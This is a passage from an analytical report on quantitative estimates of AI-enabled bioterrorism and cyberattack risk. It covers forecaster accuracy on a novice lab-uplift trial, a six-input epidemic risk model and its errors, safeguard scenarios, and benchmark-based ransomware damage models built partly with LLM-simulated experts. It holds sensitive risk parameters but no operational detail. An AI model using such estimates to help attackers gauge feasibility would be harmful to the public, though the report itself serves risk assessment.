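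The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, the virologists were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The institute's statistical tests give this ranking little support. They compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, and found no statistically significant differences (the smallest p-value was 0.065, for the virologists' forecast of the AI group). When the institute repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the groups held in a little over three quarters of the samples.

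The makeup of the 15 most accurate forecasters is somewhat stronger evidence: ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But the questions were about a single trial in which beginners struggled, so a group that expected too much of beginners would do badly on most of them. With easier tasks, the virologists might have been more accurate than the other groups.

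The ranking also depends on whether forecasters are judged on the success rate or on the uplift from AI. The virologists expected far too many people to succeed, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.3, which is almost exactly the pooled estimate. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. Uplift matters more than the success rate for assessing AI-added risk, and the virologists may have predicted it better. However, dividing one median by another is a crude way to calculate expected uplift, and the interval around the measured uplift is wide enough for either group to be right.

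The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and specialists more broadly, on 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had known answers by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so this comparison also gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### How the risk forecasts moved

The institute also asked the 77 respondents to estimate the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by attack or laboratory accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

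The direction of this change is fairly solid. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. The size of the change is less certain. One of the institute's charts has 0.2% where the text has 0.3% because, according to a footnote, one figure covers all 77 original respondents and the other only the 65 who returned. Leaving out twelve people can therefore move the median as much as the news did. Because respondents saw the results and their colleagues' forecasts together, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the trial.

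The institute then asked the forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 rose to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded and still only 5% of the internet group, a fivefold uplift. The estimate was 1.3% if half the participants succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did.

These answers lie close to a straight line, with each extra percentage point of laboratory success adding about 0.02 percentage points of yearly risk. Extended to zero success, the line gives a risk of about 0.2%. This suggests that most of the 0.3% does not depend on what beginners can achieve with AI, which is plausible because the question includes accidents and skilled attackers. It would also explain why a fivefold improvement in the laboratory little more than doubles the risk, and why the real result moved the median so little.

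The answers aren't fully consistent, however. Before the results came out, respondents' median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and their median risk estimate was 0.3%. When given a hypothetical 2026 result in which 25% succeeded, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. The scenarios differ in other ways, such as how well the internet group does, and the medians come from different people. Still, respondents seem to have been more alarmed by a similar success rate when the researchers presented it as a hypothetical result than when they expected it themselves.

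The 2025 panel put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet that survey's median forecast was only 0.3%. This was the same as the 2025 panel's forecast with no condition attached, even though the second survey asked about a slightly broader event. The new respondents may have held different views, not heard about the test result, or trusted safeguards that the earlier question left vague. People may also react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one. Whatever the reason, the second survey is evidence against treating 1.5% as the real risk once a model has passed the test.

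### Errors in opposite directions

One panel of forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, and a later panel overestimated how often people using AI would succeed in a laboratory. The same institute recruited both panels, partly from similar professions, so it is reasonable to consider their mistakes together.

In an unconditional forecast, such as the 0.3%, the two errors have opposite effects. Expecting a capability to arrive later than it does makes the risk estimate too low, while overestimating how much it will help amateurs makes the estimate too high. The errors may partly cancel, but the net error could go either way.

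The conditional forecasts are easier to judge. The 1.5% forecast required respondents to infer how dangerous a model would be from its test score. The trial is evidence that this inference was too strong, since participants had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists, and used it among others. The same panel didn't have to make that inference when it gave 1.25% for a world in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, because that forecast starts from what people can do. The later panel gave almost the same figure, 1.3%, for half the participants succeeding, which suggests that forecasters are consistent about what widespread laboratory skill would mean for the risk. This doesn't show that they are right, because neither check covers later parts of the problem, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic or how far one would spread.

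The 15 forecasters who predicted the laboratory results most accurately gave only slightly lower estimates of the risk than the full panel. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. That is half the panel's final figure, which is a small difference given how uncertain such estimates are.

### What the trial leaves out

Making a virus outside the trial would be harder in some ways. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory containing everything participants needed. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone acting alone would have to obtain the materials and use the product of each step in the next, so completing the three tasks does not show that a person could make a dangerous virus.

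Other features of the trial probably made success rarer than it would be outside the trial. Participants had 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. Righetti, who worked on the trial, argues in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials may understate what AI can do, because people take time to learn to use it and other developers take months to build tools around a new model. He still thinks the result justified somewhat lower estimates of the current risk. The trial covered only novices, so its result may not apply to trained biologists.

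The most obvious limit is the age of the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and notebooks and finds that the models often gave bad advice, including on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have got this part right, but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks show that only 29 had used an approach that could work. Measured against those 29, the success rate in the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about twice the rate among the 56.

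Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task. If better advice had led all of them to choose correctly, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. If results on the other tasks had stayed the same, the share completing all three would also have roughly doubled, from 5% to about 11%. These rough estimates are probably too high, since the people who chose correctly in 2025 may have been more capable than the rest.

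The forecasters expected slower progress. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They had been too optimistic about the first trial, so they may have kept their new forecasts too close to its result. If the rough calculation is about right, correcting one kind of bad advice could produce most of the improvement they expected by 2030.

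Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that AI's help has been uneven. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, a result that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts with the small gains in the laboratory. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Such a person may know more than the novices in the 2025 trial, so this judgement doesn't contradict the trial's result, but it does suggest that the result is already out of date.

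Only a repeat of the trial with current models can test the 7% forecast. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* includes a commitment to further trials, and Righetti wants one every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

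## Calculating biological risk from its parts

A forecaster's estimate of 0.3% a year combines beliefs about how many people want to cause an epidemic with beliefs about how many could. Righetti's model for GovAI estimates these separately, so people who disagree about the risk can see which part they disagree on. It covers only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people and start with a virus that an individual or a group of up to five makes and releases.

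Sandberg and Nelson had already described such attacks as a chain of steps in 2020. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites their work, and Righetti builds on it. His main addition is a way to work out a change in risk from the result of an AI test.

### Six inputs and three groups

The model multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

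Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. He counts only those who could pay for a laboratory. The table gives the values from his chapter on the inputs. An arrow shows where he changes a value for a world in which AI helps attackers.

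| Input | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Practical success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

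The group sizes have the best evidence. American universities award about 435,000 science degrees a year. Righetti multiplies this by 25 to include graduates of earlier years, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to scale the US figure to the world. This gives about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. The same method gives about 90,000 biologists, which he raises to 150,000 after looking at private estimates.

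Laboratory success is the chance that someone with the right equipment, and no interference from police, could make a virus about as complex as influenza. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could learn from online courses. In an earlier assessment, twelve experts had given highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel implied about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

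These rates depend on how long people keep trying. From studies of past plots and the panel's answers, he estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would put in three and 8% a full year. AI therefore adds the most risk if it helps people before they give up. In his hypothetical example of ten attackers, eight stop after a month, with a 10% chance of success each, and two continue for three months, with a 50% chance each, so the expected number of successes is 1.8. If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, all ten have a 50% chance, and the expected number rises to 5.

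Brent and McKelvey would probably put laboratory success higher. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND, they argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly can't get from text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for making a known virus. But accurate instructions don't guarantee success in the laboratory. In Active Site's 2025 trial, novices with newer models finished the core tasks no more often than novices without them.

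Practical success covers everything that can go wrong outside a well-run laboratory, including arrest. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent succeeded. Righetti takes his upper limit from elaborate heists, of which 18 of 23 succeeded, and his lower limit from plots against American presidents since the Second World War, of which 2 of 32 injured the target. He then adjusts upwards, because someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. Without that adjustment, multiplying the stages would understate the risk.

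The chance of an epidemic is the hardest estimate for an outsider to check, because he omits much of the reasoning as sensitive and relies on private conversations with experts. He gives little weight to the panel, whose answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale. He multiplies a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. The rounding raises all the final probabilities by about a quarter.

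He bases his estimate of deaths on natural epidemics. Most of his sources imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Much of his 2.5 million estimate therefore comes from disasters of a size that has almost never occurred.

### What the simulation gives

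Each input has a best guess and a range. Most of the ranges are lognormal, so a true value three times the middle value is as likely as one a third of it. The Monte Carlo simulation draws from these ranges 100,000 times and adds up the three groups each time. The headline figure is the median of these totals.

The AI scenario assumes that AI has reached the threshold in each of two tests. In the first, researchers give 100 science graduates three months and $100,000 each to make a virus of influenza's complexity. As in the 2025 trial, one group has the best AI models without refusals, and the other has the internet. Here the internet group may also use AI of roughly 2023 quality, so the test measures progress since then. The threshold is a 10-percentage-point increase in the success rate. In the second test, judges from the national security community rate attack plans that science graduates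 wrote with AI, and the threshold is an average rating of 7 out of 9.

| | Baseline (90% interval) | With AI help, no safeguards (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

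The difference is 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure he takes from US government guidance, so the difference comes to about $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. In his conclusion, he mistakenly gives the total, 14,000 deaths, as the increase in risk.

In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but deaths reach 52,000 a year because each epidemic is much worse.

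Models from mid-2025 had probably not passed the first threshold. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate was roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a gain of 10 points, even though that trial was shorter and used simpler tasks.

The published "expected" death tolls, 2,000 a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI, are medians of the simulated results. Expected annual harm is a mean, which a few enormous results pull upwards. This is why multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, almost twice the published 2,000. If the results are roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year at baseline and around 60,000 to 80,000 with AI. There is a case for quoting the median, because the mean depends heavily on extreme outcomes about which there is almost no evidence. But expected tolls for traffic accidents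 and malaria are averages, so the 14,000 is probably several times too low to compare with them.

Likewise, the mean probability behind the 0.15% baseline is roughly 0.35% to 0.4%. This is closer than the baseline to the 2025 panel's 0.3%, though the panel's event had a higher death threshold and included accidents and larger groups.

### Reworking the arithmetic by hand

Multiplying the estimates for each group gives its annual probability of causing an epidemic. For science graduates at baseline, 1% of 20 million people gives 200,000 who could do the laboratory work, and 26% of those leaves 52,000. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there are 0.00156 capable attempts a year. A fifth of these cause an epidemic, so the annual probability is about 0.03%. Biologists add 0.12% and everyone else 0.005%, for a total of 0.15%.

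However, the summary table at the front of Righetti's report doesn't produce this result. Its numbers are rounder, and it labels the practical stage as the share of people who would still be caught or stopped, which it gives as 67% for biologists and 33% for the other two groups. Taken literally, this oddly means that biologists get through less often than amateurs, and it gives the wrong answer for the AI scenario.

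| Values used | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table, as labelled | 0.17% | 2.4% |
| Summary table, with the practical stage read as success rates | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Chapter on the inputs | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| The same, but with 50% practical success for non-biologists | 0.19% | 2.0% |
| Published result | 0.15% | 1.05% |

Most likely, the label is wrong and the figures are success rates, as they are in the chapter. The mistake barely changes the baseline risk, because swapping the rates makes biologists less dangerous and everyone else more dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. The number of capable people shows the mistake more clearly. Taking the label literally gives 278,000 at baseline and 2.8 million with AI, compared with the published 89,000 and 981,000. The chapter's values give about 98,000 and 1.1 million, which is as close as one can expect when comparing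 a hand calculation with the median of a simulation.

Righetti writes in the chapter's text that he raised practical success for non-biologists to 50%, but the table underneath gives 26%. The published results are consistent with 26%. With 50%, the risk with AI would be 2.0%, almost double the headline figure. The model is available as an online calculator, where readers can enter either value.

### Where the extra risk comes from

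With the chapter's values, AI adds 0.98 percentage points to the yearly risk. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Laboratory success of science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.31 |
| Laboratory success of biologists doubles | 0.12 |
| Laboratory success of everyone else rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.10 |
| Twice as many non-biologists try | 0.45 |

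The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these. The other two-thirds of the added risk comes from assumptions about what else would be true if the trial had that result. These assumptions aren't unreasonable, since an AI that can coach a physics graduate through virology would presumably help a biologist too, and people may be more willing to attempt something once they think it will work. But the 1.0% figure depends on them. A 10-point gain in the trial would by itself raise the risk from 0.15% to only about 0.47%.

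The second test, of attack plans, does not change any of the numbers. Righetti explains in a footnote that two effects roughly cancel. AI makes the practical stage easier, but it also brings less capable people to that stage, who would otherwise fail there more often.

AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, despite being less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With AI, science graduates account for about 60% and biologists for 20%. Background checks on people who work with dangerous viruses would therefore cover much less of the risk than they do now.

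### How many people would try

The share of capable people who would try is the most uncertain input to the probability. Its 90% interval spans a factor of 100 for both biologists and science graduates, compared with a factor of 4 for the chance of an epidemic. If the inputs vary independently, this share accounts for about 60% of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) in the biologists' contribution and half of the variance in the science graduates' contribution. The death toll also depends on the epidemic's severity, which is equally uncertain.

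Since nobody has a record of attempts to cause an epidemic, Righetti looks for comparable events. A database lists 13 individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of those whose education is known had at least an undergraduate degree, which suggests a rate of around 0.01 per million science graduates per year. He also considers mass shootings, serial murder and pilots who deliberately crash airliners, and thinks each is at least ten times as common as attempts to start an epidemic would be.

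Righetti's closest comparison is with plots to kill the American president, for which the report gives two different rates. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because there were 32 plots in about 13 billion person-years. It isn't clear how much the error affected his final estimate of 0.03 per million for science graduates. That figure is almost exactly the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1, but he describes it as an overall judgement and doesn't say he calculated it this way.

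The appendix also gives a much lower overall rate of attempts than the model uses: one person in a billion per year, or 0.001 per million. If science graduates try at that rate, and the rate for everyone else except biologists falls by the same factor of 30, the baseline risk drops only from 0.15% to 0.12%, since most of it comes from biologists. But the risk with AI drops from 1.1% to 0.26%, so AI would add about 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.98.

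One argument for the higher rate is that databases miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that people abandoned. Public records show about one US case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least 30 times as many. A similar correction would raise 0.001 to 0.03. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a long-run average may be a poor guide to the next decade. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s.

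If the higher rate applies to everyone in each group, however, then each year 0.6 science graduates and 2 other people worldwide spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon. That would be about 80 attempts in 30 years, which is hard to believe when the database has only 13 individuals who pursued any such agent, most of whom weren't trying to start an epidemic. Either nearly all attempts go unnoticed, or people able to succeed are much more inclined to try than people who aren't. The second explanation, which Righetti mentions, is plausible, but it would make the historical comparisons even less informative about the people able to succeed.

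The evidence for biologists is even thinner. The rate of 0.3 per million has no historical comparison of its own. It is based on the panel's much higher figures, which Righetti treats as an upper limit, and on arguments such as biologists' greater awareness of the possibility. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher, but one case can't establish a rate. The public data support Anterola and colleagues' view that the evidence on biology is too thin for a numerical threshold, though intelligence agencies may have better data.

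### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review a draft, give their own value for every input, and then give an overall estimate that could differ from the model's output. Their median for the yearly risk was 0.1% at baseline (90% interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%). Their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. If a source attributes 0.1% and 0.6% to the report, it is citing these medians, not Righetti's own estimate.

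The lower figure with AI may partly reflect doubts about the share who would try. One reviewer did not raise that share because doing so seemed too speculative, and two others made the same point. Recalculating by hand with the share unchanged gives 0.68%. But the experts also expected AI to create fewer capable people, 350,000 instead of 981,000, so these doubts can't be the whole explanation.

The experts' median estimates aren't very consistent with each other. The median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If epidemics are equally deadly in both scenarios, expected deaths should triple too. The two medians probably come from different experts, as with the 2025 panel. One reviewer said they lost track of their own views while working through the stages, and five doubted that practical success was a useful input.

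The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. The reviewers read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so his numbers probably influenced theirs. He acknowledges this and saw it as a necessary tradeoff for giving them enough information. The five superforecasters had also served on the 2025 panel, and the model takes some of its evidence from that panel's answers. He says he didn't know the panel's 0.3% estimate when he arrived at 0.15%, but the estimates still share many sources.

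### Putting safeguards into the model

All the figures so far are for a world without new safeguards. Righetti writes that classifiers, filtered training data and restricted access could lower the risk substantially, but he doesn't calculate a scenario with any of them. Each safeguard acts on particular inputs to the model, so calculating such a scenario would mean changing those inputs.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes nine measures that RAND proposed in August 2026, most of which fit clearly into the calculation. Restricting access to sensitive data and certain biological tools would reduce laboratory success. Control of materials and early detection would reduce practical success, and deterrence would reduce the share who try. RAND counts outbreak preparation as a deterrent, but preparation would also make epidemics less likely and less deadly. *Building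 Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND workshop where 22 participants drew up measures along the same chain and considered how each might fail.

Axios doesn't report how much risk any of the nine measures would remove. The strengths in the following table are invented, and the risks come from the chapter's values.

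| Safeguard | Inputs it changes | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.13% |
| Developers keep AI's help from 90% of would-be attackers | Laboratory success and share who try, for those 90% | 0.25% |
| Screening and policing halve practical success | Practical success, for everyone | 0.56% |
| Both | All three | 0.13% |

The last figure is below the original baseline of 0.15%, but screening and policing alone would have cut that baseline to 0.08%, so AI still adds about 0.05 percentage points.

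The second row depends on who the remaining 10% are. People patient enough to get past a model's safeguards are probably also patient enough to finish the laboratory work. If the 10% who get through include 30% of those who would have succeeded with AI's help, the risk is about 0.45% instead of 0.25%. Someone who has heard that AI makes an attack easy may also attempt one even if the safeguards hold, and some of these people will succeed without AI's help. If the share who try stays at its higher level for everyone, the risk rises only from 0.25% to 0.28%.

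A comparable model with open weights would raise the risk far more, back towards 1.13%. Screening and policing would still work, which is a reason to have them as well as developers' safeguards, even if the safeguards appear stronger in the calculation.

### Why a score isn't a probability

For the second test in the AI scenario, Righetti set a threshold of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", on a scale from a RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, published in January 2024. In that study, teams of three played attackers and wrote plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and judges scored the plans. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, or "problematic", and the study found no significant difference between the two kinds of team. That result is mainly of historical interest now because it concerns the models of 2023.

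Plan scores, such as 7 out of 9, are ordinal, which means they rank plans without measuring how far apart they are. A score of 7 doesn't mean that a plan has a 78% chance of working, or that it is twice as likely to work as one that scores 3.5.

Multiplying such scores makes the problem worse. Suppose judges rate each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, and the five scores correspond to success rates of 1%, 5%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A two-stage attack that scores 3 on both stages gets 9 points and has a 16% chance of success. One that scores 2 and 5 ranks higher, with 10 points, but has only a 4% chance. Dividing by the maximum score to get a percentage doesn't fix this. An attack that scores 2 on each of three stages gets 8 points out of a possible 125, or 6.4%, when its real chance of success is about 0.01%.

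RAND has also developed a scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design. Scores can be useful for deciding which tools or plans deserve attention first. But multiplying them, or putting them in the same table as the percentages from Righetti's model, makes sense only if each score level has a stated probability.

Some scales come with probabilities. The twelve experts whose assessment Righetti cites called a novice's chance of success "remote", which they defined as 0–5%, so he could compare their answer with his other evidence. That range is still wide for this calculation, in which raising science graduates' chance of laboratory success from 0.1% to 5% raises the baseline risk of an epidemic from about 0.13% to 0.28% a year.

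## Turning cyber benchmark scores into expected damage

Righetti's model has one threshold for each of two tests, so it gives no estimate for an AI system that scores a little above or below them. The nine cyber models that Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025 assign expected damage, in dollars per year, to each level of performance on two hacking benchmarks. Anyone with a new system's test scores could in principle look up how much damage it would enable. The link between scores and damage consists almost entirely of judgement, and for eight of the nine models that judgement came from a language model. All nine also assume that attackers can use AI without restriction.

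### Six steps from a score to a sum of money

The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking.
2. Split the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
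4. Choose key risk indicators, in this case two benchmarks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a distribution of annual damage.

The models use RAND's five-level scale of attackers, from amateurs to the most capable states. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, and dropped any that seemed unrealistic or in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Because of this last criterion, if AI raises the damage in most of the nine scenarios, that is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

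To estimate the chance of success, they divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. If an attacker can try two independent methods for the same step, with chances of 30% and 40%, the step has a 58% chance of success (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58).

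The baseline is meant to describe attackers whose AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task. It comes from police and government reports, security companies' statistics and past cases, and one expert reviewed each model. But the data mostly cover the two or three years before the study, and in May 2024 GPT-4o could already solve 12.5% of the tasks in one benchmark. The baseline may therefore already include some help from AI, which would make the measured uplift slightly too small.

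SaferAI chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, from more than 20 candidates because they were realistic, had clear scores and were still too hard for existing AI. Cybench is a set of about 40 security puzzles, while BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests whether an AI can deceive people, which is most of what phishing involves.

Each estimate uses a Bayesian network to link benchmark scores to the factors and attack steps, and those to annual damage. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each quantity given the values of those it depends on. In effect, these networks multiply uncertain inputs. Many Bayesian networks can also use an observed result to update the estimate of what caused it, but these are too simple for that because the experts estimated each step's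 chance of success only for the case in which the previous step had worked.

### Ransomware against a medium-sized firm

Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario. In it, a criminal group of about ten people, with resources of around $1 million, uses ransomware supplied by a larger gang. The group breaks in through a flaw in a firm's internet-facing software, copies and encrypts the firm's files, and demands money. The targeted firms have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

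The experts considered an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Real systems don't fit this pattern exactly, so the modellers have to convert a system's score into a single hardest task. They can rank Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 42 tasks, and the modellers treated these as the 20 easiest. But the experts had answered questions about only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest of those among the easiest 20 ranked 11th. The modellers' estimate for the AI of late 2025 therefore assumes a system that solves about half as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

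BountyBench's 47 tasks have no natural order of difficulty, so language models ranked them from easiest to hardest. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The modellers assumed that Codex could solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. Codex had solved only two of those 14. For the human experts' version, the modellers then moved to a nearby task that the paper's text ranks 13th and its table ranks 16th. If the table is right, they should have moved down to the task ranked third under their own rule, and the estimate assumes a more capable AI than the score supports. This error would have the opposite effect to the one on Cybench.

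SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two, for a total of 200 numbers per round. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the experts' reasons, and the experts answered again.

The experts spent much of the discussion on limits that AI doesn't remove. Some thought the main obstacle for new groups was getting a ransomware gang to accept them, and one gang, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could save established groups a lot of technical work, but more attacks attract more attention from the police, and ransoms depend largely on what a firm can afford. But the experts generally agreed that an AI able to solve the hardest BountyBench tasks could raise the chance of breaking in to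 close to 100%.

The table shows how to estimate annual damage from such judgements. The figures without AI come from Murray and colleagues, except for the two marked with an asterisk, which are invented. All the figures with AI are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50* | 75 |
| Breaks into the network | 60% | 75% |
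| Runs its own code there | 50% | 55% |
| Gains higher privileges | 70% | 80% |
| Moves to other machines | 65% | 65% |
| Encrypts the files | 80% | 85% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 30% |
| Ransom | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $200,000* | $200,000 |
| **Annual damage** | **$251 million** | **$786 million** |

Without AI, multiplying the success rates of the five technical steps gives an overall rate of about 11%, so 10,000 attempts lead to 1,092 successful attacks. Each costs an average of $230,000, which includes recovery and a 30% chance of a $100,000 ransom. With AI, there are 1.9 times as many attempts and the success rate is 1.7 times as high, so the damage is 3.1 times as large. SaferAI's model keeps the baseline value for steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. The table omits these steps, and including them would lower both totals without changing the ratio.

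AI could raise the success rate here at most about ninefold, from 11% to 100%. The number of groups, the attempts they make and the damage they do have no such limit, and the experts disagreed far more about these factors. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Past data don't give reliable estimates of these factors either. According to figures the paper cites, the average payout to LockBit's partners fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the gang. That sixfold fall in one year is larger than many of the AI effects that a model like this is meant to detect.

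As in Righetti's simulation, a few very high results pull up the mean, which is the "expected" damage. In the human version of this model, more than three quarters of the simulations produce less damage than that.

### How well language models imitated the experts

Repeating this exercise for the other eight scenarios would have required thousands more estimates from busy people. Murray and colleagues instead gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompting it to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

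They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the answers with those of the human experts. The probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a step that already succeeds 80% of the time leaves little room to disagree about how much AI could improve it. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

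Because the model multiplies three quantities together, simulated experts who are 54% lower than the human experts on each one produce a total that is a tenth of the human one. Being 6% lower on all six probabilities would reduce the total by just 31%. The actual gap between the two estimates of how much AI raises the damage could exceed a factor of ten, and nearly all of it probably comes from the quantities.

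Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The nine humans were a convenience sample, and one of them gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. The prompt for the simulated network defender included an instruction to be conservative about attackers' abilities, which may have produced some of the caution that SaferAI observed. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though, according to the prompt, that AI could also solve all the easier ones. Their uncertainty didn't grow consistently with the AI's capabilities, whereas the humans' did.

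Their narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. For quantities, SaferAI fits a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 200 but could be anywhere from 100 to 2,000, which gives a mean of 483. A simulated expert thinks that AI raises the most likely number to 220, with a range from 150 to 300, which gives a mean of 222. The mean in the model therefore falls by more than half, even though the expert believes that AI slightly increases the number of attackers.

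### Results for the nine scenarios

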